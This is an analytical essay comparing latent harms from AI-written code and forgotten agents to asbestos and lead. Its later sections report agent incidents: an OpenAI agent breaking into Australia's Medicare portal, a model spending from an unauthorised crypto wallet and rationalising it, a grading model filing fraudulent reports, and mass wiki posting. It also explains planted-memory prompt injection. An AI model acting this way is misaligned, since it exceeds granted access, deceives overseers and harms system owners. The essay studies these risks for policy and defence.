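A mistake that a model repeats across many programs is harder to repair than a flaw in a shared component. The Log4j developers could publish one corrected version for everyone. When a model has written the same mistake separately into a thousand programs, each owner has to find and repair it, and the other owners won't learn from a CVE entry for one program that theirs are flawed too. The model's developer can correct the model so that it stops making the mistake in future code, but this does not repair the programs already written.

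The most speculative way insecure code could spread is through training data. Developers train models on public code, which now includes a lot of AI output, so flaws could pass from one generation of models to the next and become more common. Nobody has demonstrated this for security flaws. *SoK* (2025) tested a related mechanism by showing six models insecure code in their prompts. The insecure examples amplified flaws by only 1.0–5.5%, which was not statistically significant. Reading an example in a prompt is different from training on millions of them, so this is only mild counter-evidence. Veracode's pass rates, flat or slightly rising since 2025, don't suggest deterioration either.

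Invented package names are the route that Doctorow described in his lecture. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Someone had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but researchers or defenders may have registered others to reserve the names. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that had contained malware before the registries removed it.

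Researchers have measured the invented package names and their registrations, but not the number of victims. The delay is also usually short, because installation fails at once if nobody has registered the name, and the developer notices. The danger is greatest when an attacker has already registered the name, or when the name stays in installation instructions until an attacker registers it. Agents could avoid most of these mistakes by looking packages up before using them. Churilov tested models without such checks.

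### Counts of AI-linked CVEs

Some flaws from AI-generated code already appear in public vulnerability records (CVEs). Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* linked 78 CVEs to AI tools between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, and rated 43 of them high or critical. It scanned 46,831 security advisories, so the confirmed cases make up about 0.2%. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to trace a flaw to the commit that introduced it.

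The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Three months of data are too few to establish a trend, and one project can dominate the counts. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Georgia Tech page concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

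Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number of cases is 5 to 10 times higher than this total, or roughly 400 to 800. OpenClaw, for example, had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but his team could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI were gone. The multiplier is a guess from projects like this one and may be wrong for others.

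Even a complete count would not measure the stock of flaws, because the register lists a flaw only after someone finds it. A rising count could mean that developers are adding flaws faster or researchers are finding them faster. If owners install the patches, faster discovery reduces the stock while the count rises, but many owners already have a backlog of patches they haven't installed.

### Three kinds of debt

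Writers often describe these problems as debt. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy explains that in technical debt, the principal is the work needed to fix the code, and the interest is the extra effort that every later change requires until someone fixes it. Developers can notice this continuing effort, whereas a latent flaw may cause no trouble for years and then do all its damage at once. Most of the issues that Liu and colleagues counted, such as unused variables, are technical debt but not latent harms, because they inconvenience later programmers but endanger no one.

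Later repair work is also a poor guide to how much technical debt there was. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (Craig, Barlog and colleagues, 2026) studied open-source projects with signs of AI use. Two people reviewed 100 changes that might have left structural work undone, and could attribute delayed work to only three of the changes. The rest of the apparent debt was ordinary maintenance, work done before or with the change, or an error in how the software selected cases.

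In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) uses the term to mean relying on answers that work although nobody knows why. His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 but researchers explained only in 1995. Intellectual debt makes insecure code harder to remove, because a team that never understood why a program works will struggle to repair it safely.

Technical debt can usually be traced to whoever took it on, but intellectual debt can arise between systems that nobody planned to connect. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers whose automatic pricing rules would each have been harmless alone. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the cheaper copy of a used book about flies cost more than $1.7 million.

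*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* uses the term AI safety debt for what it will cost to catch up when the safety measures for an AI system have fallen short of what the system needs. Catching up may require solving open scientific problems, whereas programmers have known how to fix SQL injection for decades. A flawless program written by a poorly controlled model would add to AI safety debt without adding to the stock of software vulnerabilities.

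### Who bears the cost

A company usually has to deal with its own technical debt, but a contributor to an open-source project may submit code and leave volunteers to maintain it. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, people made most of the later changes to agents' code. *AI Debt* (2026) describes a similar shift of work outside software, in which judges, teachers and clients have to check AI output that AI users did not verify.

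Technical debt can also harm people outside the organization that owns the software. In 2012 a failed routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. Zittrain attributes the failure to technical debt and reports that one man spent a weekend in jail because he could not make bail. The bank learned of the failure immediately and had to repair its own systems. But when an attacker quietly copies customer records, the customers may bear much of the loss without knowing which program caused it.

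This affects r, because owners have the most reason to remove problems that cost them money. AI-labelled commits removed more code smells than they added, but the reverse was true for security issues, which fits that incentive. This is weak evidence, though, because Liu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: code smells follow repetitive patterns, while fixing security issues requires understanding what the program does. If the incentive does matter, better repair tools will reduce the stock of insecure code less than their abilities suggest, because owners will use them first on problems that cost them money.

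## How long software flaws stay hidden

A flaw that does no harm today can suddenly cause large losses when someone attacks it. The third condition (delay) requires that the harm come long after the flaw is introduced. Software flaws often do stay hidden for years, but for a different reason than asbestos disease does.

### Biological, observational and triggered delays

In a biological delay, damage develops slowly inside the body. In an observational delay, damage is occurring but nobody has measured it. In a triggered delay, no harm occurs until someone exploits a flaw or circumstances change.

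Mesothelioma usually takes decades to develop after a person inhales asbestos. *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* followed blue asbestos workers in Western Australia. By the end of 2008, there had been 329 cases of mesothelioma among them, and it accounted for almost 10% of the men's known deaths. Diagnosis came an average of 35.4 years after exposure, with a range from just under 13 years to 58. That average will rise because the mine closed decades ago, so any new case will come long after exposure. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics among Malignant Mesothelioma* reports averages in South Korea of 33.7 years for mesothelioma and 40.1 years for asbestos-related lung cancer. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* gives about 38 years for asbestos cancers there. Removing asbestos from a factory during those decades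 protects new workers but does not help those who have already inhaled it.

With low-level lead poisoning, the delay is mainly in detecting the damage, which seems to begin early. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005) pooled seven studies that followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy. Children with 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored about 4 IQ points lower than children with 2.4, after adjustment for differences such as the mother's intelligence. The next 10 micrograms were associated with a further loss of about 2 points, and the 10 after that with about 1. The loss was steepest at levels where children show no visible signs of poisoning, so finding it requires comparing groups of children whose blood lead has been measured. Adjustment cannot rule out every other effect of poverty.

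An unexploited vulnerability has a triggered delay. The SQL injection flaw described earlier can sit harmlessly in a clinic's website for years until an attacker uses it to copy every patient's records in an afternoon. Flint's lead pipes also had a triggered delay, but the trigger was a change in the water, whereas attackers look for flaws on purpose. An observational delay can follow, lasting from when the attacker copies the records until somebody notices.

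### How long flaws live in open-source projects

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough study of this question. It covers 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) from 11 large open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It gives lifetimes for 5,436 of them, measured from the commit that introduced the flaw to the commit that fixed it. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to 3,169 days for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

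Finding the commit that introduced a flaw is much harder than finding the fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated when that commit was made from the history of the lines that each fix changed or that were next to the change. They checked the method on 1,171 CVEs whose origins developers or other researchers had already identified. It overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average, and the errors for individual flaws had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so only averages over many flaws are reliable.

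GitHub reached a similar figure using a different method. Its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) reports that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks before disclosure, and that a fix then took only 4.4 weeks. The 218 weeks is probably an overestimate, because GitHub counted every version that an advisory listed as possibly affected. Even so, most of the delay came before anyone knew about the flaw.

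How long a flaw stays in the code also differs from how long attackers can exploit it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) counts the exploitable period from the release of the faulty version until the user installs the patch. A flaw that developers fix before release is therefore never exploitable, while one they fixed years ago remains exploitable on every machine that still runs the old version.

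Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, examined 125,183 Linux kernel bugs, using the label developers put on a fix to name the commit that caused the problem. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median 0.7, but 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years. A developer fixing one bug in 2006 introduced another that lasted 19 years. Reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running one test repeatedly.

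Only 158 of these bugs had a CVE number, so Qu's data mostly concern ordinary errors. Vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel lasted much longer in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, at 4.7 years on average. The studies used different methods and covered different periods, but a gap in this direction makes sense because users report ordinary bugs that annoy them, while a vulnerability may cause no trouble until someone exploits it.

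Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% of those introduced in 2010 to 69% of those introduced in 2022. She warns that recent bugs cannot yet have long lifetimes, but treats this share as a fair comparison. It is only partly fair because it covers only bugs found so far, so every 2022 bug found in 2030 will lower the 69%. The 0% is also implausible. Kernel developers did not widely use the label until some years after 2010, so the data probably omit bugs that they fixed quickly before then.

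All these studies omit flaws that nobody has found, so the true lifetimes are longer than the measured ones. They also cover well-known projects that many people inspect. AI-generated code is mostly too young to include, since a flaw introduced in 2025 cannot have a four-year lifetime yet. Lifetimes could be much shorter for code that AI tools inspect continuously. The data from Alexopoulos and colleagues would not show this, because they end in 2020, long before such tools worked well.

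### Whether old code gets safer

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, like radioactive decay. Whatever a flaw's age, the chance that someone fixes it within the next year is then the same. With a mean lifetime of 1,501 days, the chance is about 22%:

1 − e^(−365/1501) ≈ 0.22

This is an estimate of r in the stock model, but only for flaws that someone eventually finds. It is close to the quarter assumed in the earlier illustration.

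Google (2024) uses this decay to argue that old code gets safer. If people keep fixing flaws at this rate and add no new ones, about 30% of the original flaws remain after five years, so new code has 3.4 times the flaw density of five-year-old code. With the shorter flaw lifetimes seen in Android and Chromium, the ratio is 7.4. Both ratios are calculated from the exponential formula, not from counts of flaws in old and new code.

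Google's Android offers more direct evidence. Around 2019, the Android team began writing new code in languages that prevent memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not. Such flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the code was still in the older, unsafe languages. The old code got safer as people repaired it and stopped adding to it.

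Alexopoulos and colleagues are more cautious. The average age of the flaws that developers fixed rose by about 43 days per year. They think it more likely that developers were introducing flaws at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were running out of new flaws and catching up with old ones. The second explanation should have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed exponential. In some projects, such as Chromium, the age of the code rose faster than the age of its vulnerabilities, which suggests that parts of the code were maturing.

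Code gets safer with age only if someone finds and fixes its flaws, and a small company's internal program may get no such attention. Google's result also depends on introducing fewer new flaws, whereas AI tools may be introducing more.

### From disclosure to attack

Attacks can begin within hours of a flaw becoming public, but published figures on the delay seem to contradict one another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate from Google's threat researchers. *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (Rapid7, 2026) and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) both use data from the security company Rapid7. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses 495 vulnerabilities newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026.

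| Source | Delay measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kutscher | Patch release to exploitation | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws | Median of 5 days and mean of 28.5 days in 2025 |
| Pogorelec | Disclosure to exploitation | Within a week for 71%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Garrity | CVE publication to first known exploitation | Median of 80 days, first half of 2026 |

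The negative mean indicates that attackers often used a flaw before a patch existed. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers used for months before the patch can pull the mean below zero, so it is a poor measure of the typical case. Rapid7's report counts newly disclosed, severe vulnerabilities. If its timing figures cover the same group, they leave out old flaws that attackers have only now begun to use.

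Garrity's figure includes those old flaws, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how many there are. Attackers had exploited about 23% of the 495 vulnerabilities by the day of publication, and another 15% within the following month. But for 30%, the first known exploitation came more than a year after publication, and for 55 (11%), more than four years after. Few cases are therefore close to the median of 80 days.

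These delays leave out the time before disclosure or the release of a patch. If a vulnerability was in the code for four years before it was published and attackers exploited it a day later, its latency was still four years. Attackers sometimes exploit flaws in new products sooner. Garrity reports that in 2026 attackers used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software. LangFlow first appeared in 2023, so those flaws were at most about three years old.

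AI is probably making attacks on known flaws faster. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the rise mainly to flaws that already had patches, which attackers can study to find the original flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before its patch was public, when he had only a rough idea of what the flaw involved.

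However, early attacks have not yet increased as fast as disclosures. According to Garrity, attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in earlier periods, even though new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months. Attacks after disclosure seem to be getting faster, as his median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share exploited on or before publication day also fell, from 29% to 23%.

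### Whether removal in time makes the comparison fail

The main objection to treating software flaws as a latent harm like asbestos is that a hidden flaw harms no one until someone exploits it, and its owner can remove it before then, whereas doctors cannot remove inhaled fibres. This objection holds for many flaws. VulnCheck's list grew by only 1.4 exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 CVEs published in the first half of 2026. This suggests that most flaws never do any damage, although the ratio is not the chance that a given flaw will ever be attacked, because some attacks come later and others go unseen.

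The objection is weaker when the comparison is between equivalent stages. An unexploited flaw is like a sealed asbestos board in an attic, which the owner can also remove in time. A copied medical record is like an inhaled fibre, since neither can be undone. In asbestos disease the long delay comes after this irreversible step, while in software it usually comes before. Searching for software flaws can therefore prevent harm in a way that screening former asbestos workers cannot.

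This advantage helps only if owners repair flaws before attackers find them. By May 2026, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had reported to them, though many of the reports were recent.

Attackers also choose when a software flaw causes harm, and they can hit hundreds of organisations at once, whereas the Wittenoom workers fell ill over several decades. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe how one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management server, using two flaws disclosed four days earlier. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents made their first break-in in less than four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The total eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

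The attackers in that campaign targeted many copies of one product. When a language model repeats a mistake in thousands of unrelated programs, an attacker has to find each program and adapt the attack to it. Agents that write exploits in hours reduce this work, so simultaneous attacks on a recurring AI-written flaw are plausible, but the print-server case does not demonstrate them.

Stolen data is the software harm most like an inhaled asbestos fibre, because it cannot be taken back. A clinic can repair its website in minutes, but it cannot recall records that a thief has copied, and patients cannot change a diagnosis the way they can change a password. Removing flaws early from software that holds such records matters almost as much as removing asbestos early. It matters much less for a program whose failure would only interrupt work until someone restores a backup.

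### Date faults, unpatched flaws and undetected breaches

A latent harm can have a well-known cause. The 32-bit Unix clocks will run out in 2038, decades after programmers chose the 32-bit format. The trigger is a date that no attacker can move. Some programs reach the limit early. One that calculated the final payment on a thirty-year mortgage could have failed in 2008. Owners can plan repairs around the deadline, as with the year-2000 fault, so a date fault meets the third condition but gives little support to the conditions about neglected warnings and lost traces.

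A flaw that is public but unpatched also counts as a latent harm if the damage comes late, as it did for the 30% of newly exploited vulnerabilities that had been public for more than a year. Some of those delays may be shorter than they appear, because VulnCheck can date only the first attack that somebody noticed. Owners needed to know that they were running the affected software, and to install the patch if one existed. More searching for flaws would not have helped them, because these were already on a public list.

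A breach that goes unnoticed for a year is harder to classify, because the intruder may copy the data on the first day, and then only the discovery is late. The harm is latent in the same sense as low-level lead poisoning, where the loss also comes before anyone measures it. Such long breaches are unusual. Kutscher reports that in the cases Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, the median time to discovery was 14 days, and 122 days for espionage. But intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program, went undetected for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so a victim that discovered such an intruder would have deleted the record of the break-in about ten months earlier.

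## Delayed harm from deployed agents

Unlike an intruder, an agent usually has access to a system already, because its owner gave it an account or a key to do its work. It can therefore send a file to the wrong person, pay a false invoice or delete a record, so it meets the first condition (hazard) even when the code it writes is flawless. Whether it meets the second and third conditions (build-up and delay) depends largely on what stays in place after a task ends.

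### How an agent's harm can come late

An agent can keep running after its owner leaves. Suppose a sales manager sets up an agent that emails the company's price list every Monday to everyone in a folder called "partners", and then leaves. Two years later, a colleague who has never heard of the agent adds more contacts to the folder, including one at a competitor. The next Monday, the competitor receives the prices. The agent is the same as it was two years earlier, but the contents of the folder have changed. Similarly, Flint's lead pipes were already in place when the city switched its water source without adding corrosion control, which caused more lead to leach into the water.

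An agent's access can also outlast its task. An agent logs in to a system with a credential, such as a password or a long string of characters called a key or token. Most organisations treat agents like the accounts that ordinary programs use, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Developers write long-lived credentials into configuration files, where nobody reviews them. For example, an agent might move a company's files to a new storage provider over one weekend. If its key stays valid for years, anyone who finds it during that time can read the files.

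*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to tools and data. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service grant limited, temporary access. It also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files. Of those, 2,117 (about 9%) were valid, so anyone who read the files could have used them.

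Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an attacker can plant false information in them. For example, an attacker might email a company a document with a hidden line saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent that files the document saves the new account number. When the supplier sends a genuine invoice three months later, the agent pays the attacker. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes work showing that planted instructions can carry over between sessions in this way. An investigator who reads only the payment log will find nothing odd, because the agent saved the false account number in a session months earlier.

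Small configuration changes can add up to a large one. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), someone approves an agent to read a calendar, and it later gains access to email, files or payments. No one has deployed new code, so no code review takes place. A meeting invitation with hidden instructions could have done little harm when the agent could only read the calendar, but now it could lead to a payment.

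Agents that depend on other agents are harder to stop. A manager might cancel a travel-booking agent that has already passed the hotel search to a second agent. The second agent still has the company's card number and books a room the next day. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) deals with how to withdraw permission from an agent that has delegated part of its work. A dependency can also fail less noticeably. The owner of an agent that supplies exchange rates might switch it from daily to monthly figures without telling the people whose agents use them.

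These examples are hypothetical. The figures on keys show that the conditions for such harm are common, but not how often the harm follows.

### Zittrain on agents set going and forgotten

Zittrain applied his asbestos comparison to agents in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a Lawfare podcast episode about his article in *The Atlantic*. He says that agents, to varying degrees, work out their own steps towards a general goal, act on the world outside the chat window, and keep running without anyone's attention. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, as people do with domain names, and leave the agent running. In one example, which he calls a "curse", a person with a grudge spends $500 on a bot that harasses somebody wherever their name appears online, and the bot continues long after its owner has forgotten the grudge.

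He compares such agents to space junk, which collides with other junk and breaks into more of it. The asbestos comparison is about records, because nobody keeps an inventory of where models are running, who set them up and what they were supposed to do. If a problem appears later, it will be hard to find them all. Labelling models as people install them would be much easier than tracing them afterwards.

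He proposes three remedies:

- Agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, like that of a financial adviser who may not pick investments for the commission. This addresses conflicts of interest more than delay.
- Agents should have a "time to live". On the internet, each packet of data carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. An agent would similarly stop after a set number of steps until a person restarted it.
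- Agents should carry a label like a car's licence plate, which leads to the owner without revealing the owner's name to everyone. A cap on liability for labelled agents would encourage people to use it.

An agent keeps running only while somebody pays for its computing and the model's developer still offers the model. Orbital debris needs no upkeep, so the space junk comparison overstates how long agents last. Many forgotten agents will stop when a credit card expires. The keys and accounts they used cost nothing to keep, so these can stay valid after the agent has gone. Abandoned access therefore resembles asbestos more than abandoned agents do.

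### How many agents organisations run, and who owns them

Surveys suggest that many organisations could not list all their agents. In one from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 82% of organisations had agents they had not known about, and only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Token Security, which sells identity security for agents, commissioned the survey, and 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026, according to The Paypers. In a second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

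In the first survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident with agents in the past year, compared with 47% in the Cloud Security Alliance's second. A gap that large between similar groups suggests that the answers depend heavily on what people count as an incident. Claw Times names another vendor, Zenity, as the sponsor of the second survey, so both sponsors had products to sell to companies worried about agents.

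The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said it could not detect unauthorised agents in its own systems. The 26% figure may be too low, since a company that has never looked for such agents may wrongly believe it could find them.

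Each of these surveys covers a single point in time, so they do not show whether the number of unowned agents and unused permissions is growing. It most likely is, because few organisations retire agents systematically and the use of agents is spreading. The build-up condition is plausible for agents, but the evidence is weaker than for code, where researchers can count flaws in public repositories.

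Developers publish little safety information about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 2025 and found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Four agents that could run on their own had no documented way to stop them, and on some business platforms the only option was to stop every agent at once. Some of these features may exist without being documented, and only four developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked them for corrections. Even where an agent can be shut down, customers need documentation to know how to do it.

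### The Medicare portal breach

The best-documented case of an agent breaking into a government system is a good test of the delay condition. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

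OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email until the next afternoon, and staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the public learned of it around 24 September and that it may have extended to three other government systems.

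The unauthorised access involved no delay, but detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 to tell Services Australia. Services Australia did not detect the breach on its own in those 83 days. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept access. If that is right, little further harm should follow. If the agent had copied patient records or left itself an account, that morning's access could have caused harm years later.

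### OpenAI's other published cases

On 16 September OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models under a voluntary scheme, which it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later it had published 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. It published four of the June cases in the week of 16 October, and had learned of three of them only in August or September.

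In one case, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Its written reasoning included the argument that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the most recent of the 19 cases, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

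| Case (2026) | Delay before the act did harm | Delay before OpenAI found it | Further delay before disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | None | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days, to the agency |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June | None | 67–96 days | About 2–6 weeks, to the public |
| Fraudulent grading reports, 6 October | No harm reported | Up to 10 days | Within the same 10 days |

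The October case looks like progress, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. But a list published in October could not include any case from that month that takes three months to find. Studies of recent software bugs likewise miss the bugs that have not yet been found.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers rebuilt deleted pages of a dormant German wiki and found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and some employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Better monitoring would not have shortened the delay between those employees learning of the posts and the public hearing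 of them, because the delay was in disclosure.

No one can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from these cases, even by dividing 19 by billions of runs, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the review can only have counted what it recognised as misbehaviour. The agents in the Medicare and wallet cases were also internal or under test. A company whose agent misbehaves on a customer's system may have no comparable archive of runs to search, so it could take longer to detect the misbehaviour or never detect it.

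Legal deadlines would shorten only part of the delay. Under the European Union's code for AI providers, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these periods begin when the company becomes aware, and that the reports go to authorities, not the public. A five-day rule in Australia would have brought the Medicare email forward by more than three weeks, but it would not have reduced the weeks that passed before OpenAI noticed.

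### Registers, identifiers and expiry dates

A register would supply the inventory that Zittrain says is missing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes a record for each agent with a unique identifier, an owner, a creation time and a list of permitted tools. Adding a tool would require fresh approval, so the calendar agent could not acquire payment rights unnoticed. But careless teams won't register their agents, so a register works much better if the organisation's systems deny credentials to any agent that isn't on it.

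An expiry limit works even if everyone has forgotten the agent, but when it takes effect depends on whether it counts steps or calendar time. Zittrain suggests counting steps. A limit of 1,000 steps would quickly stop an agent caught in a loop, yet if the price-list agent takes five steps each Monday, it could run for almost four years, well past the week when it emails the competitor. A calendar date would have stopped it sooner. Owners may approve renewals without thinking, as Zittrain says people do when an app asks for permissions. But if the owner has left, nobody will approve the renewal and the agent will stop. A useful agent may also stop at a bad moment, but owners usually notice this quickly, which makes it easier to deal with than a key that someone else finds years later.

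Automatic withdrawal of access is the strongest of these proposals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends credentials that are valid for minutes and renew themselves while the agent is working. If the 2,117 working secrets on GitHub had been of this kind, nearly all would have expired by the time anyone found them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent with revoked access may keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems, which an attacker could revive. Removing an agent fully also requires deleting its identity from every list of permissions and transferring or closing whatever it owned. *Always-On Agents* found almost no research on retiring a token when its authority lapses, or on undoing what an agent did under it.

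Agent identifiers that outsiders can read are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues that regulators will need ways to identify the people who use agents to do harm. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, only 7 of the 30 agents they examined published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites verify where they came from.

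Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that the techniques people use with human agents should also work for AI agents. This is largely right for leftover access. Companies already close employees' accounts when they leave, and they could assign every agent to an employee, then shut it down or transfer it to a named successor the day that employee leaves. Getting companies to do this is difficult because an agent has no salary or last day of work to remind anyone that it is still there.

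### Latent harms and late reports

The Medicare breach and the wallet payment were ordinary incidents that became known late. The harm was done almost immediately, and OpenAI had records of it. Faster review and an earlier warning to the victim would have removed most of the delay, without any of the institutions needed to deal with asbestos.

Unused keys, planted memories, widened permissions and forgotten agents are latent hazards that, like unexploited vulnerabilities, cause no harm until something triggers them. Incident reports will mostly miss them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents broadly enough to include events that could have caused harm, but a key that has sat unused for three years is not an event, so organisations have to search for it. None of the cases described here involved a long gap between an agent's act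 and the harm. The argument that agents will cause latent harm therefore rests for now on the mechanisms and on surveys showing poor management of agents and their access.

The Medicare case did expose one latent hazard, a flaw in the portal. According to OpenAI's email, the server would carry out instructions that anyone sent through its public reporting page, with no account or password. The flaw existed before the agent found it, and Services Australia did not learn of it until 83 days after that. OpenAI knew about it for at least the last 29 of those days.

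## Early warnings and limits on new use

The fourth condition, neglected warnings, requires early evidence of harm and a failure to act by those who could have limited it. Asbestos and lead clearly meet it, while AI-generated code has had early warnings and a partial response. Asbestos and lead companies kept some of what they knew private for decades. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the flaw in its portal.

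### Asbestos up to the 1989 ban

Physicians recognised asbestosis by 1900, and Britain adopted dust rules for asbestos factories in 1931. American companies kept quiet about the same evidence. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The next year, asbestos companies began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on terms that let them control publication.

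By 1943 the laboratory's director had found lung tumours in most of a small group of mice that had inhaled asbestos. The experiment lacked a proper control group, so it did not prove that asbestos causes cancer, but it justified a larger one. Instead, the companies had the cancer findings removed before the laboratory published its results in 1951. Simpson's letters became public only in the 1970s, through lawsuits. According to GAO, workers' lawyers in the first successful injury suits presented evidence that manufacturers had known of the dangers and concealed them, or could have foreseen them.

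Researchers had linked asbestos to mesothelioma by 1960, yet American consumption rose for another 13 years. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created OSHA, which cut the national workplace limit from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1971 to 0.1 in 1994. These limits reduced what workers inhaled, but builders could still put asbestos into walls and pipes.

A ban needed a different law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. TSCA required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review new chemicals before sale, but let tens of thousands of existing ones, including asbestos, stay on the market without testing. To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk". *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) describes asbestos as EPA's test case for this power. The agency announced its plans in 1979 and issued a ban on almost all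 asbestos products in 1989.

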